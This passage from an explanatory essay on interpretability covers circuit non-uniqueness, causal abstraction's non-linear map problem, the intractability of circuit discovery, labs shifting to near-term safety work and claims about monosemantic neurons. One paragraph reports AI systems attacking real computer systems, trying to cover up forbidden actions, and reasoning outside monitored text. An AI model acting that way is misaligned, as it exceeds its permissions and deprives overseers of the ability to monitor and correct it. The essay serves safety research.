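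How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Either circuit predicts the XOR network's output, but someone who wanted to stop the network from computing XOR would need to know about both. Similarly, finding one correct route from the background to the answer is enough to show that a VQA model can use a shortcut, but removing the shortcut requires finding every such route. A compact proof can use any explanation that leads to a valid guarantee, so the explanation doesn't need to be unique.

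In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) identify a deeper problem with causal abstraction, the idea behind InterpBench's training. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that swapping a variable has the same effect as swapping the activations mapped to it. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition doesn't require them. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted.

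This is because, if every input produces a different pattern of activations, a powerful enough map can identify the input, run the algorithm itself, and pick activations that make the network produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Their maps perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for this task, even though those models can't do the task.

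Powerful probes have the same weakness. Restricting the map to be linear makes an accidental match much less likely, but it also excludes real information that a model stores in another form. That may include the signal for which patches belong to the same object, which Li and colleagues needed a quadratic probe to read. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an added assumption about how models encode information. Researchers can at least repeat the analysis on a random network, because a map that does equally well there is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

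### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if researchers agreed on what counts as the right circuit, finding it could take too long. Tiny-LXMERT, the small VQA model in the VisQA study, has 136 attention heads and therefore about $8.7\times10^{40}$ possible subsets of heads. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether better algorithms can avoid searching every subset. They proved that, for ordinary feed-forward networks, many natural circuit-discovery problems are intractable, including finding the smallest circuit that preserves the output. Many remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough.

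These are worst-case results, so a trained network may be easier to analyze than the hardest network of its size. Researchers also rarely need the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues show that some weaker problems are easy, including finding a circuit that works and has at least one component it can't do without. For tiny-LXMERT, one could list the heads in any order and test the first half. If those heads are enough, the next test uses fewer heads, and if not, it uses more. After about eight tests, this finds a point where the first $k$ heads work and the first $k-1$ don't, so head $k$ is necessary in that circuit. The other heads in the circuit may be useless, and a different order may give a different circuit.

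### Full understanding or present-day safety

Some leading interpretability teams no longer treat a complete account of a network as their main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but has shifted over the past year towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

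Lindsey gives several reasons. Safety researchers already need to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect a model. Reading a model's output and written reasoning may also become less effective, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that inspect activations could detect what the text leaves out. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators want to know what led to those decisions.

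The problems with uniqueness matter more for some of these uses than for others. A monitor needs to detect bad behaviour reliably, and researchers can measure that on known cases without deciding which of several circuits is the true one. But researchers investigating why a model covered something up need to find the actual cause, so a competing explanation that fits equally well is a serious problem.

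Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful about the fuller aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that a neuron with several apparent functions has usually developed from one function into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If most neurons are like this, researchers can study them directly, without first using an SAE to separate them.

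Cammarata's main evidence from vision comes from InceptionV1, an early convolutional network. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model, about 90% of neurons had one main function, with each neuron's positive and negative activations counted separately. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

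The InceptionV1 comparison is the stronger of the two because it holds size and data fixed. The Qwen figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, as Cammarata acknowledges. Heap and colleagues' results also suggest checking these figures by running the same audit on a copy of Qwen with random weights, to see how many of its neurons appear to have one job.
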